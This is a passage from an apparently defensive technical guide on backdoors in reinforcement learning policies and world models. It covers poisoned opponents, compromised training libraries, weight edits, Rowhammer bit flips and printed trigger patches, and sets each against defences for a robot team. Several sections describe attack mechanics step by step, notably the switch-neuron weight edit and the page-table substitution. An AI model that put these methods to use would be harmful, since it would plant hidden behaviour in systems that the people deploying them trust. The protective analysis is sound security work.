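Accepting opponents only as plain network weights would block SCAB in its present form, because its opponent needs separate code to switch modes. Attackers might eventually get around this restriction. BACKDOORL trained an LSTM to imitate a hand-written switch between two policies, and an attacker could try to train a single network to imitate SCAB's four modes in the same way. That network would have to learn more, and no one has shown that this works.

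The team can also test an opponent before training against it. A scripted player that repeats one action forever should lose to any competent opponent. If a SCAB opponent showed its trigger to a player repeating the target action, it would give away points. Boxing has 18 actions, so 18 scripted players would cover them all. This test takes little effort but is unproven, and an attacker could defeat it by giving away points only for a particular sequence of actions.

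Training against a variety of opponents should dilute the attack. If a malicious opponent corrupts 3% of the data when it is the only one, it would corrupt about 0.3% as one of ten. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and variety doesn't help if all ten opponents come from the same supplier. Training the opponents in-house removes this entry point but takes the time that downloading them was meant to save.

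Fine-tuning is the one defence with published figures. A team continues training the finished policy against clean opponents, hoping it will forget the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this on their BACKDOORL victims, using 1,000 normal matches and 200 passes through the data. The table gives the victim's win rate.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
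| Race, four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Blocking game, humanoids | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The victim recovered part of its strength in three games but became weaker in the humanoid race, possibly because it overfitted. Another 500 passes changed the win rates by at most about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suspect that normal matches rarely contain anything like the trigger, so training on them improves the winning behaviour without erasing the losing behaviour.

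SCAB's trigger poses the same problem, since a competent opponent rarely does nothing for four steps in a row. A clean opponent that sometimes paused for four steps and never rewarded the target action would probably work better, but the team would have to know the trigger to build one.

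## Checking the libraries used for training

A policy retrained with a compromised library acquires the backdoor again, even if the team changes the network's architecture or starts from new random weights. Uninstalling the library isn't enough, because policies already trained with it keep their altered weights. The team has to replace the library, then retrain those policies.

### A rollout buffer that alters its records

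Vyas and colleagues hid their library attack, TrojanentRL, in the rollout buffer, which a development team's training script imports from the installed library. They chose the buffer because observations already pass through it, so the attacker doesn't have to change the script. Earlier attacks of this type on image classifiers hid the backdoor in a middle layer of the network. These attacks needed an extra connection from the original image to that layer, and someone reading the main script might notice the connection.

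On nearly every step the malicious buffer works like an ordinary one. On the rest, the attack goes roughly like this:

1. A white patch appears in the corner of the observation.
2. A small detector inside the buffer recognises the patch.
3. The buffer replaces the reward with one that favours the target action.
4. The next policy update makes the target action more likely when the patch is in view.

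The paper doesn't make clear which code adds the patch during training. It is presumably the buffer code, since the attacker controls only the library. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the attack changes actions. The text describes changing rewards rather than actions, but the table of access requirements lists changes to both.

The finished policy runs without the buffer. Its architecture is normal and the backdoor exists only in its weights, so an engineer who inspects the robot's software after training will find no malicious code.

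### Results on six games

Vyas and colleagues trained agents for 80 million steps and altered 0.025% of the steps (0.020% on Pong), or about 20,000 per game. The table compares the results with those of TrojDRL, which makes similar changes but needs access to the training run.

| Game | TrojDRL clean return | TrojDRL return drop | TrojDRL success | TrojanentRL clean return | TrojanentRL return drop | TrojanentRL success |
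|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Breakout | 94.9% | 53.1% | 26.9% | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% |
| Q*bert | 78.0% | 75.4% | 32.9% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% |
| Space Invaders | 95.5% | 72.6% | 26.8% | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% |
| Seaquest | 76.2% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Beam Rider | 90.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100% |

The average return drop is 80% for both attacks. This is expected, because similar false records should have a similar effect wherever the attacker inserts them.

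Vyas's thesis reports four of these games and gives much smaller return drops for TrojDRL on three of them: 3.13% on Breakout (53.13% in the paper), 5.35% on Q*bert (75.35%) and 32.63% on Space Invaders (72.63%). Only the first digits differ, so one version probably contains copying errors, but it isn't clear which. If the thesis is right, TrojDRL barely worked on Breakout, which would explain why its success rate there was close to chance. TrojanentRL would then do far more damage than TrojDRL on these three games, although the thesis calls its advantage modest.

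The thesis also describes the training differently from the paper, giving 20 million steps and a poisoning rate of 0.03%, yet its TrojanentRL results match the paper's to the second decimal place. Two separate sets of training runs would be unlikely to agree that closely, so at least one description is probably wrong. The table is good evidence that the attack can work, but weak evidence of how it compares with other attacks.

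### Retraining with the same code

Vyas and colleagues extend their untested claim about retraining to fine-tuning, and so to BIRD and SHINE, two methods for removing backdoors from finished policies. The claim assumes that the defender uses the original training code for the defence. Vyas writes in the thesis that he didn't test the attack against defences because he aimed to show that such an attack is feasible.

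The argument is convincing for full retraining, which repeats the original conditions, but less certain for short fine-tuning. At the paper's poisoning rate, a run of one million steps would contain only about 250 altered steps, and nobody has measured whether that is enough to preserve a backdoor against a defence designed to remove it. However, some defences deliberately show the agent a suspected trigger and train it to behave normally in response. If the buffer's detector recognised that trigger, it would poison the defender's own examples by overwriting their rewards.

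None of this protects the attack from a defender who uses different code or examines the finished policy without retraining it.

### Compromised packages in practice

According to PyTorch, users got the fake torchtriton package because Python's installer, pip, gave the public index PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own index. The attack lasted about five days and affected only nightly versions of PyTorch installed with pip on Linux. The malicious program ran only if the user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default.

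The XZ Utils backdoor was in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the compression library. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told users to go back to a clean version such as 5.4.6 in *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024). According to *CVE-2024-3094*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the build process extracted ready-made machine code from a disguised test file and used it to change functions in the library. Any program linked to the library could then be affected, even if its own source code was clean. In much the same way, a malicious buffer could affect a policy trained with it, even if the rest of the training code is clean.

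The case closest to reinforcement learning involved PyTorch Lightning, a library that runs training loops, in April 2026. The developers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as compromised, with code that appeared to harvest passwords and access keys. Users had to assume that their machines were compromised, replace their keys and rebuild from a clean state.

None of these attacks planted a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy. The first and third targeted private data, and the XZ code could give outsiders access to a computer. But the PyTorch Lightning attack put malicious code in a training library, which is where TrojanentRL is hidden.

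A training backdoor would probably take longer to find than the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. FutureSearch discovered that compromise because the malicious code kept launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. A buffer that alters one step in 4,000 doesn't cause crashes or need to contact an outside server. Vyas also cites a user study in which practitioners were very unlikely to spot backdoors hidden in the code of minor components.

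### Pinned versions and hashes

The quickest protection is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including packages that other packages depend on. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. A plain list of version numbers, such as the output of `pip freeze`, doesn't give this protection because it has no hashes.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from the library's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of installations had no pinned version and took the latest.

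PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in, for example, the last three days. That would have been more than enough to avoid the compromised LiteLLM releases, but probably not the XZ Utils backdoor, which survived from one release to the next. A subtle change to a rollout buffer could go unnoticed for even longer. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so the team needs a way to let urgent updates through.

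As with a dataset, a matching hash doesn't show that the file was clean when the team recorded its hash. If the parcel-robot team had created its lock file with Lightning 2.6.3, the team would have kept installing the malicious version on every machine for as long as the file was available.

### Signed builds and provenance

The next check is where the package came from. Provenance is a record of the source code, the build platform and the process that produced a file. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

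| Build level | Main requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 would help with a case like torchtriton, because an impostor can't produce signed provenance from the genuine project's repository. It could also expose a package that someone uploads directly with a stolen password. But the check works only if the project publishes provenance. After the attack on LiteLLM, its maintainers adopted a publishing method that supports provenance, so users probably had nothing to check before then.

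A malicious package can also have valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages. The attacker submitted a code change from outside the project, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the project's privileges. The code poisoned a cache that the official release process later used. During the release, code from the cache read an identity token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious package files. Their provenance named the right repository, workflow and build platform, and their signatures were valid.

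According to SLSA, the build platform met only level 2, and the isolation required at level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. Some reports had said that these packages reached level 3. The packages would have passed a check for the expected builder. But the official runs had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes.

Even SLSA level 3 shows only that the platform faithfully built the package from its source. If a trusted maintainer commits a malicious buffer to the official repository, the package will still have valid provenance. Version 1.2 of the standard adds a Source Track, which records who made a change and whether it went through the required review. This makes it harder for one person to hide a change, but reviewers can miss a few lines in a buffer. A package's level is also independent of its dependencies' levels.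 A working draft, SLSA's *What's new*, proposes a Dependencies Track to help producers manage third-party risk.

The robot team can also sign its finished policy. The signature lets the robot confirm that the weights haven't changed since signing, but it doesn't show whether the policy was trained with a malicious buffer. A training record that lists the hash of every library is more useful, because the team can use it to quickly find all the policies it must retrain if one of those libraries turns out to be compromised.

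### Comparing a package with its source

A team can also compare the package it installed with the source code in the project's public repository. This would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM version, which had no corresponding release on GitHub and contained an extra file that ran whenever Python started.

The comparison would have been harder to interpret for XZ Utils. According to an analysis published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the release archives contained a build script very different from the public original. But archives for projects written in C often differ from the repository for legitimate reasons, so a reviewer could have dismissed the mismatch. The disguised test files were in the repository too, so they would have matched.

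For compiled packages, the team can use a rebuilder, an independent party that builds the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, a clean rebuild and a tampered package will differ. A rebuilder wouldn't have inherited the poisoned TanStack cache, but it would still reproduce a backdoor in the source code.

Someone has to read or test the code to look for that kind of backdoor. A rollout buffer is a good place to start because it has few functions. It may normalise rewards or calculate how much better an action was than expected, but there is little reason for it to check for a pattern of pixels.

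The team can also write known records into the buffer, read them back and compare. If the buffer altered 0.025% of records at random, checking about 18,400 records, or only eight fills of a 2,560-step buffer, would give a 99% chance of catching at least one change. No one appears to have tried this on TrojanentRL, and an attacker could evade it by having the buffer start altering records only after several hours of training. Repeating the comparison during real training would be safer, as long as the comparison code doesn't come from the same library.

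### Retraining with an independent implementation

If doubts remain, the team can train the policy again with a library from different developers. No other measure here removes a library backdoor without anyone having to find it. The new run must start from fresh weights, because continuing from the old policy would carry the backdoor over.

The two libraries also need to be independent in practice. Both may rely on PyTorch, or one may have copied its buffer from the other. Writing a new buffer and keeping the rest of the old library takes less work and would stop TrojanentRL as published. However, an attacker who controls the library could put the same logic in the code that calculates the policy update.

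The main obstacle is that training again with a second library takes as much computing as the first run, and probably more engineering. Vyas and colleagues note that practitioners avoid changing third-party components because even small changes can noticeably lower performance. So a weaker policy from the second library isn't evidence that the first was malicious. Similar scores don't show that the first library is safe either, because a well-designed backdoor leaves normal performance intact.

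A new library also leaves the other entry points open. A simulator that contains Daze would plant the backdoor again whichever library the team used. The robot team normally starts from a navigation policy it downloaded instead of fresh weights.

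## Checking downloaded policies and world models

The parcel-robot team's downloaded navigation policy could be an altered copy with a nearly identical name. Vyas suggests an attacker could present such a copy as an improved release. Start-ups are likely victims because many can't afford to train a strong policy themselves.

An attacker may even obtain the account name that users expect. Vyas and colleagues cite AIJacking, a weakness in how the model-sharing site Hugging Face handled renamed accounts. After an account changed its name, someone else could register the old one, and software that still used the old name could receive the new owner's files.

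### One switch neuron per layer

InfrectroRL, the attack that edits a trained policy's weights, takes minutes on a single GPU. It turns one neuron in each layer into part of a hidden path from the trigger to the action. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs 0. The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer at random and edits it:

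1. Set its weights to zero for every input outside the trigger region, so the rest of the image can't affect it.
2. Choose the trigger's values. Where a weight is positive, the best value is the highest the input allows. Otherwise it is the lowest. No other pattern in the region gives a larger total.
3. Make the remaining weights large, then set the bias so that the trigger gives a small positive total, λ.

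Any other pattern can only lower the total. For an observation s, the total is

λ − Σ |wₙ(sₙ − Δₙ)|

where the sum covers the trigger region, wₙ is a weight and Δₙ is the trigger's value for that input. The neuron stays silent whenever the sum is at least λ.

Take a neuron with four inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of 2, −3, 4 and 5. The trigger region covers the first three inputs, so the attacker changes the last weight to zero. The best trigger is (1, 0, 1), which gives a weighted sum of 2 + 0 + 4 = 6. A bias of −5.9 then leaves λ = 0.1.

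- With the exact trigger, the total is 2 − 0 + 4 − 5.9 = 0.1, and the neuron fires.
- If the first input is 0.9, the total is 1.8 − 0 + 4 − 5.9 = −0.1, and the neuron outputs 0.
- If the second input is 0.1, the total is 2 − 0.3 + 4 − 5.9 = −0.2, and the neuron again outputs 0.

The fourth input makes no difference in any of these cases, but the size of the other weights matters a great deal. With weights of 0.02, −0.03 and 0.04 and the same λ, the total could never fall more than 0.09 below its maximum, so the neuron would fire on every image.

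A signal of 0.1 is too weak to decide an action. In each later layer, the attacker therefore picks a neuron that receives the previous switch neuron's output and strengthens the connection:

qₗ = g · qₗ₋₁

Here qₗ is the output of the switch neuron in layer l, and g is the amplification factor. (The paper uses γ for g, the same letter as the discount factor.) With g = 12, the value in Vyas's main experiments, a signal of 0.1 grows to 1.2, 14.4 and then 172.8 over three layers. The attacker sets the output layer's weights so that this signal suppresses every action except the target.

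### Results on Atari

Vyas and colleagues edited PPO agents that other developers had trained and published. The thesis covers four of the same games, and some of its results are very different.

| Game | Clean return, paper | Return drop, paper | Success, paper | Clean return, thesis | Return drop, thesis | Success, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
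| Breakout | 100% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 40.0% |
| Q*bert | 85.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 73.4% | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% | 62.0% |
| Seaquest | 87.3% | 97.6% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Beam Rider | 94.4% | 75.6% | 100% | – | – | – |

On Breakout, the clean return and return drop are the same in both versions, but the success rate falls from 99.9% to 40%, so target actions may have been counted differently. That wouldn't explain the results on Q*bert or Space Invaders, where all three figures differ. In both versions the trigger badly disrupts play, but it is less certain that the attacker controls the exact action.

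The choice of target action hardly affected the damage. Vyas suggests that an agent repeating any one action tends to stand still or drift into a corner, which is disastrous in these games. But on a delivery robot, "stop" and "accelerate" would have very different consequences.

### A bound on lost return

Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much ordinary performance the edit can cost. If the hidden path stays silent without the trigger, the edited policy behaves like the original with that path removed. Write J for the original policy's expected return and Jₚ for the return after the removal:

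|J − Jₚ| ≤ 2r_max [γd/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

Here r_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, B measures the size of the removed weights, and σ is the spread of the randomness in the policy's actions. d is an upper limit on how much the change in policy alters the probabilities of moving between states.

Suppose r_max = 1, γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and B = 0.01. If d is zero, the edit lowers the return by at most 2. If d is 0.01, the bound rises to 200, even though discounted rewards of at most 1 can't add up to more than 100. The bound is therefore useful only when the edit barely changes how the agent moves through its environment.

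The theorem assumes a fully connected network with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and continuous actions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Atari agents choose from a short list of actions, and their networks normally begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across the image. According to the appendix, the result extends easily to more layers but not to convolutions. The proof also removes one input from the whole network, whereas the attack takes over a neuron in each layer. Measured returns are therefore better evidence of stealth than the theorem.

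### Suppressing the switch at run time

The clean returns in Vyas's thesis need careful interpretation because they come from a modified version of the edit. Vyas writes that the basic edit worked less well in some games, including Breakout, so he added a step that prunes the altered weights whenever the observation doesn't contain the trigger.

A file of fixed weights can't change itself when the trigger appears, so another program has to inspect each observation, detect the trigger and change the weights before the policy acts. The attacker would need to run code inside the robot's control software, which requires far more access than publishing an altered file. An attacker with that access could replace the robot's action whenever the trigger appeared, without editing any weights.

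The extra step also changes what the clean return means. A score of 100% on Breakout shows that the agent plays well without a few of its neurons, but not that it plays well when the altered neurons stay in place and must stay silent. Pruning them would make no difference if they were always silent without the trigger. The conference paper doesn't mention pruning at run time, so it isn't clear which version produced its figures. Vyas also tested different values of λ, but only on images with the trigger, so those tests don't show which version was used.

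As with supplied opponents, the robot team can load the weights alone and run them with its own code. This would leave out any suppression code, so ordinary tests might reveal a switch neuron that fires at the wrong moments.

### Retraining a trajectory model

*TrojanTO* attacks trajectory-optimisation models, such as the Decision Transformer, which treat control as sequence prediction. Such a policy predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the reward it should still collect. It learns by copying recorded actions, so false rewards have little effect on it. When *TrojanTO* varied the reward attached to the target action, the results hardly changed.

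The attacker instead takes a finished model and trains it further on a few recordings, about 0.3% of the trajectories in the benchmark datasets. The attack has three parts:

- Filtering: the attacker keeps only long trajectories, which usually come from successful episodes, so that the model doesn't learn bad habits.
- Poisoning: the attacker copies each training batch, leaves one copy alone and adds the trigger to a single state in the other.
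- Alternating training: the attacker adjusts the trigger and the weights in turn, then fixes the trigger halfway through and trains only the weights.

The weight updates reduce the sum of two errors:

‖π⁺(δ(s)) − a⁺‖² + μ‖π⁺(s) − a‖²

The first term is the distance from the target action a⁺ when the trigger is present. The second is the distance from the recorded action a when the trigger is absent, and μ sets their relative weight.

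The experiments covered six simulated tasks, three types of model and three target actions. An attack counted as successful if every part of the action came close to the target at a single triggered step. The average success rate was 71.9%, and the attacked models kept 91.4% of the clean return. BAFFLE reached 36.9% with 10% of the data poisoned, but it was unlikely to do well on this measure because it relies on false rewards and aims to lower the return.

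Results varied widely around the average. With the Decision Transformer, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on Half-Cheetah but only 36% on Hopper and 30% in a maze. In a simulated kitchen, it succeeded 97% of the time but kept less than half of the clean return, which a buyer would probably notice. Success also depended on the target action. In preliminary tests on Walker2D, it was above 99% for targets at either end of the allowed range and 11% for a target of zero.

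In a persistent version of the attack, a single appearance of the trigger made the model repeat the target action for up to 15 more steps. The model's input covers only a limited stretch of recent history, so the effect ends once the trigger is no longer in it.

Fine-tuning was the only defence that worked well. On Half-Cheetah, further training on 10 clean trajectories brought the attack success rate close to zero and preserved normal performance, although the model's responses to the trigger remained close to the target. Pruning the smallest weights left the attack success rate at 100%. Activation clustering did not detect the backdoor, apparently because the large differences between state, action and reward activations hide the trigger's small effect. A team that retrains a downloaded policy on its own clean data may therefore remove this backdoor without knowing it was there, but results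 from one task are weak evidence for relying on retraining.

### A world model that teaches the wrong action

Fine-tuning was less reliable in *When the World Lies*, where the attacker supplies only a world model. The victim trains or runs its own controller on clean data and never sees the trigger beforehand, but the controller still takes the attacker's action.

The world models in this study have two parts. An encoder e turns each observation o into a compact latent state z, and a transition function f predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The experiments used two kinds of controller. With DreamerV3, the victim trains an actor on episodes that the world model generates. With LeWorldModel, a planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, samples again near the best sequences, and carries out the best one it found.

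To attack an actor, the attacker chooses an ordinary latent state as an anchor, z*, and a distant state as a trap, z_trap. The attacker then trains the world model to meet four conditions:

- Any observation with the trigger leads to the anchor: e(δ(o)) ≈ z*.
- The target action keeps the agent at the anchor: f(z*, a⁺) ≈ z*.
- Any other action leads from the anchor to the trap: f(z*, a) ≈ z_trap.
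- No action leads out of the trap: f(z_trap, a) ≈ z_trap.

The victim's actor trains in this imagined world and learns that only the target action is safe at the anchor. It first encounters the trigger after deployment, when the encoder maps the triggered image to the anchor and the actor takes the target action. Daze works in a similar way, but it has to show the trigger during training.

Because a planner has no actor to manipulate, the attacker runs a differentiable approximation of the planner while poisoning the model, and adjusts the model until planning from a triggered image yields the target action.

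The table shows task success for the planner and return for the actor. The last column measures how closely the triggered actions point in the target direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Controller and task | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, Reacher | 81% | 78% | 10.7% | 0.95 |
| Planner, TwoRoom | 88% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.89 |
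| Planner, PushT | 90% | 82% | 1.3% | 0.88 |
| Planner, Cube | 72% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 0.69 |
| Actor, Walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Actor, Cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Actor, Quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
| Actor, Walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the victim trained its actor to run. Four of the six joints followed the target and the other two moved the opposite way, but the return still collapsed. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's task, but must know whether the victim will use an actor or a planner, because each requires a different attack.

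On Reacher, the red patch used as the trigger caused some of the damage by itself. It cut success with a clean world model from 81% to 52%, though it did not push the arm in the target direction. On Walker walk, the patch had no effect on a clean model. All the tests were in simulation, and none used a printed trigger in front of a real camera.

The backdoor is active only while the trigger is visible. In one Reacher test, the patch appeared for 100 steps in the middle of each episode. The match with the target was 0.02 before, 0.88 during and 0.06 afterwards, and the arm then finished its task. An operator who checked only whether the arm finished would have missed the backdoor.

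Moderate fine-tuning on clean data preserved normal performance on Walker walk but left the backdoor intact, with a return of 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold closed the gap between the two returns, but the return without the trigger fell to 648. The same treatment cut a clean world model's return to 156, so it is hardly usable as a repair. On Reacher, fine-tuning made the actions match the target less often, but the success rate with the trigger was still only 8%.

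### Checking the file

The robot team should download its policy from the original developer's account, fix the exact version and compare the file's hash with one the developer published elsewhere. This comparison catches an altered copy, whichever attack produced it. A hash on the download page offers little protection, because an impostor can publish one that matches the altered file. As with datasets and libraries, neither a hash nor a signature can rule out a backdoor that the original developer planted.

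If the team has both an altered copy and a trusted one, it can compare their weights. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight, so if a supposedly improved release differs from the original in only one neuron per layer, someone has probably edited it by hand. TrojanTO and the world-model attack leave no such pattern because both retrain the model, and the resulting changes look like normal fine-tuning.

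Without a trusted copy, the team can still look for unusual weights. Each first-layer filter in the standard Atari network has 256 weights, and InfrectroRL with a 2×2 trigger would leave at most 16 of them non-zero. Training rarely produces exact zeros, but developers sometimes create them by pruning a network to make it smaller. One neuron with a few large weights, followed by a chain of strong connections to a single action, would be harder to explain. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests such a scan, and an attacker could evade a simple version by replacing the zeros with tiny random values.

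For world models, *When the World Lies* adapted DECREE, a scanner that searches for a small image change that sends many different observations to the same latent state. The adapted scanner separated poisoned models from clean ones only when the tester knew the anchor. A tester might be able to estimate the anchor by averaging latent states from clean data, since the attacker chose it in much the same way. The study didn't test this, and an attacker could choose a different anchor.

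Testing the model on the team's own task is worth doing, but it mostly catches poorly made backdoors. The poisoned Quadruped model lost a quarter of its return, which a team with a clean model for comparison would notice. A separate test compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones on prediction error and image quality, and three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range. Few teams will have seven clean models for comparison, especially if they downloaded a world model because training one was too expensive.

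## Protecting the deployed agent's memory and surroundings

A matching hash shows that the policy file on the robot's disk is the one the team approved. But the robot runs a copy of the weights that it loads into memory at startup, and checking the file doesn't check that copy. An attacker who changes the copy can plant a backdoor in a policy that was clean on release. Whether the backdoor was planted before or after release, someone still has to show the robot the trigger to activate it, and a printed sheet of paper may be enough.

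### How Rowhammer flips bits

Working memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. When a program accesses one row over and over, electrical interference makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some lose their value before the next refresh. This effect is called Rowhammer. The attacking program accesses only its own memory, so the operating system's barriers between programs don't stop it.

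Few memory cells are weak enough to flip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, found flips in 0.036% of the cells in 128 megabytes of memory. Across 20 chips, the average ranged from about 1 to 109 flips per page, the 4-kilobyte unit in which the operating system allocates memory. An attacker who needs one particular bit in a page to flip can almost always find a suitable page in 128 megabytes. The chance of finding one falls to about 3% for two particular bits and 0.003% for three.

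The damage depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits.

Tol and colleagues planted the first backdoor of this kind on real hardware by using Rowhammer to flip 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a small image classifier. The classifier still labelled about 90% of ordinary images correctly, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

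### InfRLhammer: one block of weights in place of another

Vyas adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in an attack called InfRLhammer. Like *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), it flips bits in the page table, not in the weights themselves. The page table lists where each page of a program's data sits in physical memory, and programs find their data through it.

Suppose the table places one block of the policy's weights at location 12 (binary 1100) and another at location 14 (1110). Flipping one bit in the first entry changes 12 to 14, so the policy uses the second block twice and never uses the first. The attacker can't write new weights this way, but can make the policy use some existing blocks in place of others.

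The attacker works out the substitutions in advance, on a copy of the policy:

1. Rank the blocks by how strongly a small change in each would help the backdoor, and keep the top few.
2. Calculate an ideal replacement for each of these, then pick the existing block most similar to it.
3. Adjust the trigger's pixels so that the altered policy responds to it reliably.

All three steps serve one objective, which the attacker makes as small as possible:

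L = CE(π(s), a) + CE(π(s̃), a⁺) + 0.1 · M + 5 · P

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the policy's probability of choosing the listed action falls. The first term preserves the normal action a in ordinary states, and the second favours the target action a⁺ in triggered states. M measures how far the ideal replacements are from any existing block, and P penalises pixel values that a real image couldn't contain.

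Vyas tested the attack on PPO agents with a 2×2 trigger:

| Game | Clean return | Return drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 91.0% | 92.9% | 68.7% |
| Breakout | 99.2% | 98.1% | 41.6% |
| Q*bert | 79.5% | 77.5% | 64.8% |
| Space Invaders | 82.4% | 91.1% | 76.9% |

The thesis is inconsistent about the table's middle column, return drop. By its own definition, a higher drop means more damage, so Pong's 92.9% means the agent loses nearly all its return when it sees the trigger. But the thesis labels lower values as better in the table's caption, and its discussion cites the 92.9% as a sign that the agent still plays well without the trigger.

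InfRLhammer does more damage than TrojDRL on all four games, but the thesis and the conference paper by Vyas and colleagues give different figures for TrojDRL. Depending on which figures are right, the gap in damage is 95 or 45 percentage points on Breakout, and 72 or 2 on Q*bert.

Vyas's simulation of the memory faults seems to favor the attacker in two ways. The thesis gives 128 weights as an example of a block, but an ordinary 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 weights in 32-bit format. If the experiments used 128-weight blocks, a real bit flip in the page table would have replaced eight blocks at once. The simulation also made every substitution the attacker wanted and no others.

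The timing of the substitution is also unclear. Vyas writes that the flips occur when the trigger appears, which would require the attacker to watch the camera feed and disturb the memory within moments. However, the objective trains the altered policy to behave normally in ordinary states, which would be pointless if the policy were altered only while the trigger was present. The lower returns without the trigger also suggest the substituted blocks stay in place.

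### Unintended flips on real hardware

Disturbing a memory row flips every weak cell within reach, including those the attacker doesn't want to flip. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how these extra flips affect earlier attacks. One of these attacks, OneFlip, needs only one flipped bit in theory. Roy and colleagues ran it against VGG-16, an image classifier with 93.3% accuracy, on three memory modules from different manufacturers.

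| Module | Pages with weak cells | Accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

An owner would notice any of these losses in accuracy. With ROBBIN, the attacker avoids them by designing the backdoor around the particular memory module. The attacker first maps the module's weak cells, which flip in a repeatable pattern under sustained disturbance. The attacker then tries different placements of the model's pages, applying every flip each placement would cause, and keeps the placements that strengthen the backdoor without ruining accuracy. On all three modules, the attack success rate was about 90% or more and accuracy was above 83%.

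Part of that success comes from the trigger alone. When Roy and colleagues kept a smaller classifier's weights off the weak pages, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 62% in one number format and from 90% to 49% in another. They report that the lower rates match the trigger's effect on an unmodified model. The flipped bits therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points, and the trigger patch accounted for the remainder by acting as an ordinary adversarial example.

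*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to a computer whose main processor and graphics processor share one memory. A program on the main processor flipped bits in weights that the graphics processor then used, and every planned flip occurred. Across six combinations of classifier and number format, the trigger worked 88.9% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%. The attack was easier to notice in some models than in others, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. Many robots run on boards with shared memory, such as NVIDIA's Jetson series, but Wang and colleagues tested only an Intel desktop chip.

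Nobody appears to have done this to a reinforcement learning policy. Size is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the standard Atari network has about 1.7 million weights and fills some 1,650 memory pages, while the classifiers in *BridgeHammer* ranged from 66 pages to 23,678. It is less clear whether a policy would still work after the unintended flips. A classifier that loses five percentage points of accuracy gets a few more images wrong, but an agent's extra errors can lead it into states it has rarely seen. With InfRLhammer's page-table flips, the attacker also risks a stray flip pointing the program at memory unrelated to the policy, which seems more likely to crash the robot than to give it a backdoor.

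### A printed patch on the floor

Rathbun and colleagues gave no success rates for the foam cross they showed to real robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (January 2026) reports success rates for a printed patch. Its TurtleBot3 robot steers using an 84×84-pixel camera image and 36 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that covers all directions. The attacker can put something in front of the camera but can't alter the LiDAR readings. The policy therefore receives the same patch with different distances each time, and a backdoor trained on one fixed pattern may not respond.

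The attack, called DGBA, trains the policy on many different patches. A diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise, generates each patch to suit the current camera image. Training also varies the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast, and sometimes covers part of it. The patch takes up 16×16 pixels, or 3.6% of the image, near the bottom where the floor would be.

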